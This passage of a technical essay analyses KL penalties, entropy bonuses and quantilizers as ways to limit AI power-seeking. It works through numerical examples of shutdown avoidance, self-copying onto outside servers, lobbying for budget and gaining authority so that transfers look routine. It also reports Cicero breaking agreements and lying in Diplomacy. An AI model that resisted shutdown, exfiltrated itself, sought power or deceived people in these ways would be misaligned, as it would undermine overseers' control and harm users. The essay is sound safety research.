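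For example, suppose human operators steer left one time in ten, so the prior odds of left against right are 1 to 9. With β = 1, a reward of 3 for turning left multiplies these odds by e³, or 20.1. The new odds are 20.1 to 9, so the agent turns left 69% of the time. With β = 3, the same reward counts as weaker evidence for turning left. It multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so the agent turns left 23% of the time.

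In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe a procedure that produces exactly this distribution. It draws an option from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest available reward. If it rejects the option, it draws again. If the best path is worth 5 and β is 1, the procedure always accepts that path when it is drawn, and accepts a path worth 0 in 0.7% of draws of that path. An agent of this kind filters options drawn from the reference, so it can make a rare behaviour common but can't produce one that has zero probability under the reference.

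Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the KL term belongs in the objective. A language model that only maximizes reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the KL penalty, the model's target is instead the distribution it started with, reweighted by reward.

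That variety may not be worth preserving. Someone who wants a translation may need only the best one, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants a good decision has even less reason to want the second-best option some of the time, and could add diversity to the reward directly if it were valuable. The better argument for keeping the prior is that the reward model may be wrong about unusual text, which is the reason engineers give for the penalty in RLHF. Using Bayes' rule to combine the reference with the reward doesn't establish that the reference is a good guide.

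The equivalence describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that engineers often limit the divergence indirectly, for instance by stopping training early, and expresses doubt that the formal result covers such methods. Korbak and colleagues add that their theory has not explained why other researchers saw expected reward rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The theory also gives engineers little help in choosing β.

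### How a reward makes options valuable again

With no task reward, R is zero on every path, so exp(R/β) is 1, its average is 1, and the value of every state is β ln 1 = 0. This holds for every reference policy and every β. The agent can do no better than copy the reference, so if the reference drives to the dock every morning, the agent does too. It gains nothing by moving to a state with more actions. A KL penalty by itself therefore gives the agent no incentive to seek options.

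A task reward changes this, because some paths are then worth more than others. Let x stand for 1/β and consider ln E_π0[exp(xR)], which is zero at x = 0. Dymetman shows that the slope of this function there is the average reward under the reference. Grytskyy and colleagues work out the curvature of functions of this kind, and it has the form of a variance. For small x, the function is therefore close to x times the mean plus x²/2 times the variance. Multiplying by β gives

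V(s) ≈ E_π0[R] + Var_π0(R)/(2β)

The first term is the reward the agent would get by copying the reference policy. The second is the value of being able to choose, which depends on how much the reward varies among the paths the reference policy might take. Bad outcomes increase this variance just as good ones do, which is appropriate because the agent can benefit by steering away from the bad ones.

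Suppose the dock earns the robot exactly 1, while in the workshop the reference policy earns 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so both average 1. With β = 4, the approximation gives 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 for the workshop, and the exact value is 1.124. The robot has a small reason to prefer the workshop because it can shift some probability toward the better result there. If both workshop paths earned 1, the second path would add nothing to the workshop's value.

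The approximation works only when β is large compared with the differences in reward. At β = 0.25 it gives the workshop a value of 3, more than the best path there can earn, whereas the exact value is 1.83. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes that the full expansion involves every higher moment of the distribution, such as its skew. According to Ortega and colleagues, the value of a state approaches the reference's average reward as the penalty becomes very strong, and approaches the best reward among all the options that the reference gives any probability as the penalty vanishes.

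Averaging over many goals, as Turner and colleagues did to define power, gives a more general result. Let the total reward on each path be an independent draw with variance σ². The expected variance under the reference is then

σ²·( 1 − Σ π0(path)² )

The bracket is 0 if the reference policy always follows one path, 0.875 if it splits its probability evenly among eight, and 0.999 if it splits it evenly among a thousand. For an average goal, then, a KL agent has some reason to avoid shutdown, provided the reference policy varies its behavior while switched on. When β is large, however, that reason hardly grows after the first few paths, while under an entropy bonus the value of open paths keeps rising with the logarithm of their number.

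Rare paths contribute little to the variance unless their rewards are very large. A path with reward R that the reference takes with probability p contributes p·exp(R/β) to the average inside the logarithm. If the other paths earn nothing, this path starts to dominate the average when R exceeds about β·ln(1/p). This threshold is 6.9β for a one-in-a-thousand path and 13.8β for a one-in-a-million path. Making a path a thousand times rarer raises the threshold by only 6.9β, so rarity offsets small rewards much better than large ones.

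*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) states that a non-uniform reference discourages an agent from exploring where the reference is certain and encourages it where the reference is uncertain. The formula for V supports this only when there is a reward to pursue. An agent that copies the reference incurs no KL penalty, whether the reference is certain or uncertain, so uncertainty alone does not raise V. When there is a reward, uncertainty helps because the reference gives appreciable probability to several actions, and the agent can shift toward the best of them with only a small penalty.

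### A shutdown choice in numbers

We can compare the two regularizers in a small example. A robot chooses between "off", which ends the episode, and "on", which leads to three more two-way choices and so to eight paths. Both α and β are 1, with no discount and, at first, no task reward.

With an entropy bonus, each path has a weight of 1. The eight "on" paths have a total weight of 8 against 1 for "off", so the robot stays on with probability 8/9, or 0.889. With a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, "on" and "off" each have a weight of 0.5 at the first choice, so the robot stays on with probability 0.5. The eight "on" paths split that 0.5 rather than adding to it. If the reference accepts shutdown 99% of the time, the robot stays on with probability 0.01.

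Giving one of the eight paths a reward of 5 multiplies its weight by e⁵, or 148.4, and leaves the other seven unchanged. The outcome for the last reference policy depends on how often it takes the rewarded path once it is on, so the table gives two cases.

| Regularizer and reference | Weight of "off" | Weight of "on" with the reward | P(on) without reward | P(on) with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
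| Entropy bonus | 1 | 7 + 148.4 = 155.4 | 0.889 | 0.994 |
| KL, uniform reference | 0.5 | 0.5 × 155.4/8 = 9.71 | 0.5 | 0.951 |
| KL, accepts shutdown 99% of the time; takes the rewarded path half the time | 0.99 | 0.01 × (0.5 × 148.4 + 0.5) = 0.747 | 0.01 | 0.430 |
| KL, accepts shutdown 99% of the time; takes the rewarded path once in a thousand | 0.99 | 0.01 × (0.001 × 148.4 + 0.999) = 0.0115 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

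With a uniform reference policy, the robot had no preference about shutdown until staying on could earn it a reward. Its probability of staying on then rose from 0.5 to 0.951 because of an instrumental incentive, which the KL penalty weakens but does not remove. With the entropy bonus, the robot already avoided shutdown without a task, and the reward strengthened that tendency.

In the last two rows, the reference declines shutdown 1% of the time, and the rows differ only in what it does after staying on. If the reference often finds the rewarded path, staying on is valuable, and the robot declines shutdown 43% of the time. If the reference rarely finds the path, the robot would be penalized for two unlikely choices, staying on and then taking that path. Even after staying on, it takes the rewarded path only 13% of the time. A reference that accepts shutdown therefore gives less protection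 if it is also good at the task.

The protection also depends on β. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factor of 148.4. The probability of staying on then rises from 0.430 to 0.991 in the third row and from 0.011 to 0.19 in the fourth. At β = 0.25, the probability in the fourth row reaches 0.9998. Doubling the reward at a fixed β has the same effect as halving β, because the policy depends on R and β only through the ratio R/β.

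Adding paths that earn nothing has opposite effects under the two regularizers. Suppose "on" leads to 8,000 equally likely paths instead of eight, and still only one earns 5. With the entropy bonus, the probability of staying on rises from 0.994 to 0.9999. Under the KL penalty with a uniform reference, it falls from 0.951 to 0.505, because the reference policy, once on, now takes the rewarded path with a probability of only 1 in 8,000.

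### Random actions and random outcomes

An agent pulled toward uniform behaviour and an agent rewarded for entropy can both be called random, but they randomize over different things. This is why the first can be indifferent to shutdown while the second avoids it.

Turner and colleagues discuss the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who chooses actions at random soon runs into a ghost. But a player who picked one of the game's possible endings at random and steered toward it would usually have to survive the first level, because most endings lie beyond it.

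With no task reward, an agent with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference picks each action at random. An agent with an entropy bonus instead picks at random among complete paths, which is close to picking at random among outcomes when different paths end differently. Suppose a game lasts ten steps, with three moves at each step, one of them fatal, and a dead player has only one move at each remaining step. The agent with the KL penalty survives the first five steps with probability (2/3)⁵, or 13%. The player is alive after five steps on 2,016 of the game's 2,047 complete paths, so the agent with the entropy bonus survives that long 98% of the time.

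For this reason, a KL penalty is free of intrinsic option-seeking only when the designer defines the reference over the actions in each state. The designer could instead define it over whole plans and give each plan the same probability. In the shutdown example, eight of the nine plans keep the robot on. The KL agent would copy that reference and stay on with probability 8/9, as with the entropy bonus. The value formula still holds, but the preference for staying on is now built into the reference.

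### Duplicate actions

An entropy bonus counts two buttons that do the same thing as two options. A KL penalty avoids this problem if the duplicates share the reference probability of the original action. Suppose a reference gives an action probability π0(a), and a programmer replaces that action with k identical copies, each with reference probability π0(a)/k. Every copy earns the same reward and leads to the same next state, so if Q is the reward plus the value of that state, the total weight is

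k × (π0(a)/k) × exp(Q/β) = π0(a)·exp(Q/β)

This is the weight of the original action, so the value of the state and the chance of taking some version of the action stay the same. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that splitting an option into parts, even unequal ones, has no effect as long as the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole, and the value of the whole is the corresponding logarithmic average over its parts.

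In the shutdown example with no reward, suppose the robot has nine "off" buttons instead of one. With an entropy bonus, nine paths end in shutdown and eight don't, so the chance of staying on falls from 8/9 to 8/17, or 0.47. Under the KL penalty, the nine buttons share the probability of 0.5 that "off" had before, so the robot still stays on half the time. Splitting probability among duplicate actions in this way would also have helped in the grid world of Baram and colleagues, where extra copies of the "right" action kept an agent near its starting point.

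The invariance disappears if the designer recalculates a uniform reference from the longer list. Nine "off" buttons and one "on" button would then have a probability of 0.1 each, and the robot would stay on only 10% of the time. A uniform reference depends on how the programmer divides up the actions. A reference that imitates people accurately is less sensitive to this, because its training data record how often people do something, which doesn't change when a programmer lists the action twice.

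## The case that anchoring to human behaviour reduces power-seeking

The case for anchoring an agent to human behaviour is that people rarely take drastic steps to gain power, so the agent will rarely take them either, even if its reward function has unnoticed flaws. The argument combines a theorem that agents responding only to utility tend toward power under most utility functions with a bound on how much an anchored agent can raise the probability of anything its reference policy rarely does.

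### Why responding only to utility favours power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Either a nearby ghost kills the player immediately, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. Reaching either fruit requires staying alive, and a live player can bring about more than a dead one, so the fruits count as outcomes that require power.

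If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximizer walks into the ghost. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, it goes for the cherry, and if we instead swap those of death and the apple, it goes for the apple. A maximizer ends at a fruit in four of the six ways to assign the three numbers.

Turner and colleagues' earlier theorem used the same kind of count but covered only optimal policies. The newer paper shows that the count depends on retargetability rather than optimality. An agent is retargetable if changing its utility function changes which outcome it steers toward. Let p(X|u) be the probability that an agent with utility function u picks an outcome in the set X. Its decision rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every u with p(A|u) > p(B|u), there are n reorderings of u that make the agent favour B instead. These reorderings must all differ,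 and two different starting functions must never lead to the same one.

The theorem then follows by counting. Each utility function that favours A corresponds to n others that favour B, and none of these is counted twice. So among the reorderings of any utility function, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The next table gives the probability of ending at a fruit under four decision rules. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six assignments.

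| Decision rule | Death has utility 10 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Weight each outcome by exp(utility) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |

The average is always 2/3 because these rules depend only on utilities. They give death the same probability they would give a cherry of the same utility, so over all six assignments they pick each outcome equally often. Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually stays alive. A KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference that is uniform over outcomes also produces the last rule, known as Boltzmann rationality.

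Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for all four rules, for agents that draw k options at random and take the best, and for quantilizers whose base distribution (the reference) is uniform. More generally, it holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the power-requiring set contains n relabelled copies of the other set. It can also hold for learners. For example, a program that tries five actions over 100 rounds, mostly repeating whichever looks best, is 4-retargetable from any one action to the other four.

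Less capable learners can fall outside the theorem. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, most of the possible screens lie beyond the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave that room, so no change of reward could retarget it to the screens beyond. Algorithms that explore better are easier to retarget, so the two researchers speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

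A rule that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable either, because changing the utility function doesn't change what it does. Turner names imitation learning as a more useful exception, because it trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations and so has a built-in bias toward what the demonstrators did. But an imitator has trouble doing anything its demonstrators could not. Quantilizers are meant to improve on the demonstrators while keeping most of that bias.

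### How a quantilizer limits rare events

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, illustrates the problem they address with an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the reference policy's choices, ranked by expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the procedure with human demonstrations as the reference. The agent ranks the actions from best to worst and adds up their reference probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent keeps only the part of its probability that fits. It discards all lower-ranked actions and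 divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best action that has nonzero probability under the reference.

No step in this procedure can raise an action's probability above π0(a)/q. For an event made up of several actions with a total reference probability of p, adding up the limits gives

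P(event) ≤ Σ π0(a)/q = p/q

Suppose human operators would disable the delivery robot's off switch on one day in 10,000. A robot with q = 0.1 then disables it on at most one day in 1,000. This limit holds for every utility function, including one that ranks disabling the switch above everything else. The designers also don't have to list the dangerous actions in advance.

An "action" here is a whole plan or policy, which is how Carey treats tasks with many steps. A robot that quantilized each step separately could raise a plan's probability by a factor of 1/q at every step.

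The same division by q limits harms that the utility function leaves out. If such a harm is never negative and averages k when people act, it averages at most k/q when the quantilizer acts. Taylor also proved that no strategy can guarantee a better worst case than a suitably chosen quantilizer if the designers know nothing else about the harm. A strategy that sometimes does things people never do has no guarantee, because the demonstrations contain no information about how harmful those things are.

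The guarantee fails if the omitted considerations can also be hugely beneficial. Average net harm could then be low only because large benefits offset serious harms, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions. Carey shows that when the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also ran small experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop along, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize these rewards did badly at the intended tasks, and quantilizers beat them on all three. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than pure imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. None of the tasks offered any power to gain, so the experiments support limiting optimization in general but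 don't test whether it reduces power-seeking.

Engineers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N answers from a language model and keeping the best. If the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, the chance of getting at least one such answer in N draws is at most Np, so N corresponds to 1/q.

### Three outcomes, two references

In the Pac-Man example, let q be 0.5 and let the reference give each outcome a probability of 1/3. The best outcome fits within the top half, so its probability doubles to 2/3. Only half of the second-best outcome fits, so its probability stays at 1/3, and the worst outcome's falls to 0. The quantilizer therefore reaches a fruit with probability 1/3 if death ranks first, 2/3 if it ranks second and 1 if it ranks last. The average is 2/3, the same as for the four rules in the table.

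Now suppose the reference gives death 98% and each fruit 1%. If death ranks first, it fills the whole top half, so the quantilizer never picks a fruit. If death ranks second, the better fruit's probability doubles to 2%. If death ranks last, both fruits' probabilities double, for a total of 4%, which is the upper limit p/q for any assignment of utilities. The quantilizer is more likely to pick death than a fruit under all six assignments, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

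The average over the six is exactly the reference's 2%. This is specific to q = 0.5, where the top half under one ranking is the bottom half under the reverse ranking, so the two average out to the reference. A smaller q gives less protection, as the following table shows for the 98% reference.

| q | Fruit, if death ranks first | Fruit, if death ranks second | Fruit, if death ranks last | Average | Limit p/q |
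|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% | no limit |

Once q is below 0.02, the quantilizer favours a fruit in four assignments out of six, just as it would with a uniform reference. A cautious reference exempts an agent from the theorem only while q is large compared with the reference's probability of the power-requiring outcomes.

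A KL penalty has no fixed limit of this kind, because it weights outcomes by exp(R/β). If rewards span a range of Δ, an event with probability p under the reference can rise to a probability of at most p·exp(Δ/β). With the 98% reference and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the agent reaches a fruit at most 9.3% of the time when β = 5, and at most 99.6% when β = 1. Multiplying every reward by ten would loosen the KL limit but would not affect a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking of the outcomes.

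### How much probability the theorem needs

Turner and Tadepalli's proof for quantilizers needs a uniform reference so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. Turner conjectured in a footnote that a non-uniform reference would also work, provided it gives the power-requiring outcomes enough probability. The paper makes this condition precise by requiring that every power-requiring outcome be at least as likely under the reference as any powerless one.

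The conjecture is true for three outcomes with different utilities. If death has reference probability a and each fruit has at least a, the quantilizer can favour death only when death ranks first and q is less than 2a. For any such q, a fruit that ranks first also gets more than half the probability, so the quantilizer favours the fruits in the four utility assignments where one of them ranks first.

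Larger cases are harder because, when outcomes have unequal probabilities, swapping two utilities can also move the cut-off for the top fraction, and outcomes that had no part in the swap may enter or leave it. A general proof would have to account for this. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture. It would consist of a finite set of outcomes, a reference that meets the condition, a value of q and a utility function with too few reorderings that favour power.

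Neither result would settle whether a human reference is safe. The 98% reference does not meet the condition, yet it still allows a tendency toward power when q is very small. The condition can also fail for an unsafe reference. Suppose the reference gives death a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 900 power-requiring outcomes. Each is far less likely than death, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 ends at one of them at least 80% of the time. An anchor protects against power-seeking when the total probability of power-requiring outcomes is low, and only data about the reference can establish that.

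### Whether the theorems show that agents seek power

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that the argument for catastrophe needs the very strong premise that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues proved only that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

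He also objects to counting reward functions as though designers chose among them blindly. For example, an agent might be able to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reorderings of the true moral values of these actions favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent agent to hurt her. He also doesn't think simple reinforcement-learning models are a good description of an agent clever enough to overpower humanity.

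These objections weaken the general argument for power-seeking, but they don't affect the contrast between the two references. The limit of p/q doesn't depend on how sophisticated the agent is, and choosing a human reference is one way for designers to avoid being neutral. But the objections do reduce the benefit of anchoring, because if agents without an anchor would not have sought much power anyway, there is less for the anchor to prevent.

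Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions lead the agent into it. He argues that if a sophisticated agent would recognize that all of Dreamland is much like being off, then counting states is of little use in predicting what it will do. If it would not, designers could easily remedy the threat of power-seeking by adding a Dreamland.

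A uniform reference is not dangerous in itself. If the Pac-Man example had 98 harmless endings in place of death, plus the two fruits, a uniform reference would give each of the 100 outcomes 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would then reach a fruit at most 4% of the time, as with the 98% reference. The safety of a uniform reference depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes, as with the duplicate "off" buttons, and this matters less for a human reference.

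### From reward functions to trained agents

Turner later came to see perfectly optimal policies, the setting of his first theorem, as a misleading focus for alignment. His main reason is that a reward function is a tool for adjusting a network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing it. If so, we can infer little about trained agents by counting reward functions. He has a higher opinion of the retargetability theorem because it can apply to the training process itself.

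This criticism means that "most trained agents seek power" does not follow from "most reward functions favour power", so it also weakens the general argument. The limit on quantilizers still holds, because it applies to the probabilities of the agent's actions and assumes nothing about its goals. In practice, though, a quantilizer has to learn its reference from a finite sample of demonstrations, and Carey warns that the learned version may not meet the guarantee.

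In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorem to trained agents, in one of the follow-ups Thorstad mentions. They assume that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down, and where all the states it can reach are ones it never visited in training. Reordering the rewards of those states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data.

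Suppose shutting down is optimal under one of these goals. Krakovna and Kramár swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can revisit. The agent can collect that reward many times but visits the off state only once, so it now does better by staying on if it discounts the future little enough. With n such states, the decision is n-retargetable away from shutdown. If n is nine, staying on is at least as good as shutting down under at least nine tenths of the goals.

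Turner objected that real networks do not behave as if their goals were random draws from this set. He cited a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and then look for cheese. Hardly any of the reward functions that fit the training data would lead to this behaviour, because they can assign any value to unfamiliar states. Krakovna replied that power-seeking may be predictable even when the particular goal is not.

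If Krakovna and Kramár are right, the general argument becomes stronger, and the contrast between the references is unaffected because their model has no reference policy. Turner agreed that fine-tuned language models fall outside the result if their training includes a KL penalty. But the result concerns situations unlike anything in training, and these expose a practical weakness of anchoring, because the demonstrations may not show what people would do there. A human-imitation reference then has to extrapolate, and p becomes a network's estimate. If the network puts the chance that a person would disable the off switch at 1% when the true figure is 0.01%, the limit on the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 disables it rises from 0.1% to 10%.

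## The case that anchoring moves power-seeking to human-like forms

Anchoring an agent to human behaviour through quantilization or a KL penalty makes it unlikely to do things people hardly ever do, such as disabling an off switch. But people often save money, make allies, ask for bigger budgets and try to win over whoever is in charge, so anchoring does little to discourage the agent from doing the same.

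### What an imitator can learn from people

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money and control of technologies such as computing as forms of power because both help with a wide range of goals. By that standard, which is close to Turner and colleagues' definition, ordinary business involves a good deal of power-seeking.

Several authors warn that AI systems could pick up power-seeking from humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names imitating humans and maximizing reward as the two main ways an AI could come to value its own survival. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, says that language models "may learn to imitate human drives" without anyone intending it. The discussion of David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe* includes a warning that imitators "may end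 up behaving as if they do seek to influence the world". One commenter's suggested explanation is that people come close to being optimizers, so a network that learns to predict them may become one too.

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, draws a more mixed conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human text. A taste for power could be one of them, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. But he also uses this variety to argue against the view that AI will inevitably seek power, which assumes an agent with a single goal and no other motives.

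Turner, writing on his website as TurnTrout, gives another reason why further training could strengthen the habit. Many tasks require gaining some power, so rewarding an agent for completing them also rewards power-seeking, and the agent may come to seek power for its own sake. In his examples of a mild case, the agent behaves as some office workers do. It reserves more computing time than it needs "just in case", bargains too aggressively, or skims a little of the user's earnings into its own account.

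These authors argue that AI may seek power as people do. The formula for a KL agent multiplies each path's reference probability by exp(R/β), so a KL penalty would turn an agent from unfamiliar methods towards familiar ones, though these authors do not claim this.

### Two routes to power

Suppose an agent runs a company's computer systems and has three options. The reference carries on as normal almost 95% of the time, lobbies managers for a larger budget 5% of the time, and copies itself onto outside servers one time in a million.

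If lobbying and copying each earn 4β more than ordinary conduct, both their probabilities are multiplied by e⁴, or 54.6. This gives weights of 0.95 for ordinary conduct, 2.73 for lobbying and 0.0000546 for copying. Dividing by their sum, 3.68, gives a policy under which the agent lobbies 74% of the time and copies itself about 1.5 times in 100,000.

The agent is about fifteen times as likely as the reference to seek power, and nearly all of the increase comes from lobbying. An agent that maximized reward alone would have no preference between lobbying and copying, and neither would one with an entropy bonus if each route were a single path. The KL penalty keeps lobbying 50,000 times as likely as copying, the same ratio as in the reference.

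The balance changes if copying earns more than lobbying.

| Extra reward for lobbying | Extra reward for copying | Ordinary conduct | Lobbying | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 4β | 4β | 26% | 74% | 0.0015% |
| 4β | 10β | 26% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 4β | 15β | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| 4β | 20β | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99% |

Copying overtakes lobbying when its reward is higher by more than

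β ln(0.05/0.000001) = 10.8β

The penalty moves most of the agent's power-seeking into the familiar form unless the difference in reward exceeds this threshold, in which case the agent mostly takes the unfamiliar route. An agent that needs a slightly larger budget gains little by copying itself, so lobbying would probably suffice. If its goal could use unlimited resources, copying itself might earn enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

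The result also depends on β. If copying earns 3 units more than lobbying, lobbying is still more likely at β = 1, but copying becomes more likely once β falls below 0.28. If the two routes earn the same, lowering β makes the agent seek power more often but doesn't change the ratio of lobbying to copying.

The number of unfamiliar routes also matters. Suppose the agent had 10,000 such routes, each with a reference probability of one in a million and an extra reward of 4β. Together they would have a reference probability of 1%, and the agent would take one of them 13% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the reference policy estimates such small probabilities correctly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives reasons to doubt this for references that learn by Bayesian prediction.

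### Reaching situations where people would do the same

People behave differently in different positions, and so does a reference policy that imitates them. A junior clerk rarely moves large sums of company money, whereas a treasurer does so routinely. An agent that plans ahead under a KL penalty can therefore benefit from becoming treasurer before it tries to move large sums.

Suppose moving the money earns 4β. The reference moves it 0.1% of the time as a clerk and 50% of the time as treasurer. The formula for the value of a state gives β ln(0.999 + 0.001 × 54.6) = 0.05β for the clerk's position and β ln(0.5 + 0.5 × 54.6) = 3.33β for the treasurer's. If the reference becomes treasurer 2% of the time, the agent becomes treasurer 35% of the time. The agent moves the money in 38% of episodes, compared with 7% if it became treasurer only as often as the reference.

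An agent with no KL penalty would gain nothing from the promotion if it could move the money equally well while still a clerk. With the penalty, the promotion helps because moving the money 98% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.60β as treasurer, compared with 6.7β as a clerk. The penalty thus gives the agent a reason to seek positions of authority, since people in those positions more often take the actions that serve its goal.

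The promotion does not exempt the agent from the penalty over the whole episode. The reference moves the money on 1.1% of all its paths, and multiplying those odds by e⁴ gives the same 38%. However, someone who reviewed the transfers one by one would mostly see transfers that are normal for a treasurer.

A language model could change its situation more easily, because its own earlier words are part of its state. If it first writes that a manager has given it full authority, the reference may assign a higher probability to bold actions in the next sentence.

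### Human-regularized play in Diplomacy

Researchers at Meta trained several agents to play Diplomacy, a board game about territory, with a KL penalty toward human play. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Armies can support each other's attacks, even when they belong to different players, so allies have an advantage, although only one player can win outright. If nobody does, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. The reward therefore directly measures control.

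In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL, a planning method that looks for moves that maximize the expected score minus a KL penalty for diverging from a policy trained on human games. They tested various penalty weights, β, in a version of the game without messages.

At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. With a milder penalty (β = 0.001), it beat search with no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy at predicting human moves.

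Some optimization can also make an imitator more human-like. In chess, adding search to a network that imitated players rated about 1900 raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. Weakening the pull toward the imitator further lowered accuracy to 52.4%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, and that pure imitation captures this planning poorly. By the same reasoning, an agent that optimizes moderately for power might resemble an ambitious person more closely than a pure imitator would.

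Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a version of piKL to train an agent called Diplodocus through self-play. They ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game with one agent against six humans. Diplodocus-High was trained with a stronger pull toward human play than Diplodocus-Low.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
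|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty toward it | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker KL penalty toward it | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to an imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14%. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the order of the top three agents is uncertain, but DORA is clearly behind. DORA had achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where it needed no allies. In the full game, a player needs other people's cooperation, and DORA had never learned how people play. In this setting, anchoring to human play helped the agents gain more territory.

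The KL penalty did little to restrain Diplodocus's final choice of moves. After the first turn, the agent played with β = 0.0001, so a gain of 0.001 in expected score could make up for a move being about 22,000 times less likely under the human reference. The reference had more influence during training and on the agent's predictions of other players.

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One described Diplodocus-Low as "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like", but noticed strong moves that he would not have expected from a person. Another praised Diplodocus-High for sparing weak allies whose territory it could easily have taken. The third thought Diplodocus-High acted mostly in its own interest. The agents clearly pursued control, mainly through signals, alliances and attacks that people recognized.

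### Cicero's words and promises

Cicero, a later agent from Meta, also negotiated in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), entered it in 40 online games, where it averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents. Cicero chose the action with the highest value of expected score plus β ln π0(a), with β = 0.003. If people were 1,000 times less likely to take one action than another, the less likely action needed an expected score about two percentage points higher to be chosen. Cicero used a larger β to predict the other players' actions, on the assumption that they would stay closer to typical human play than it did.

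Cicero's reference policy depended on the conversation, so an offer of support could change the moves it predicted for both sides. Before sending a message, Cicero estimated how everyone would act afterwards and discarded messages that would lower the expected score of its own plan. Cicero therefore chose its words for the situation they would create, although it was mainly trying to influence other players' behaviour rather than the reference policy's predictions for its own moves.

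Cicero's developers tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases in which Cicero broke agreements and lied. In one game, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. In another, it implied to a player that it was a person with a girlfriend.

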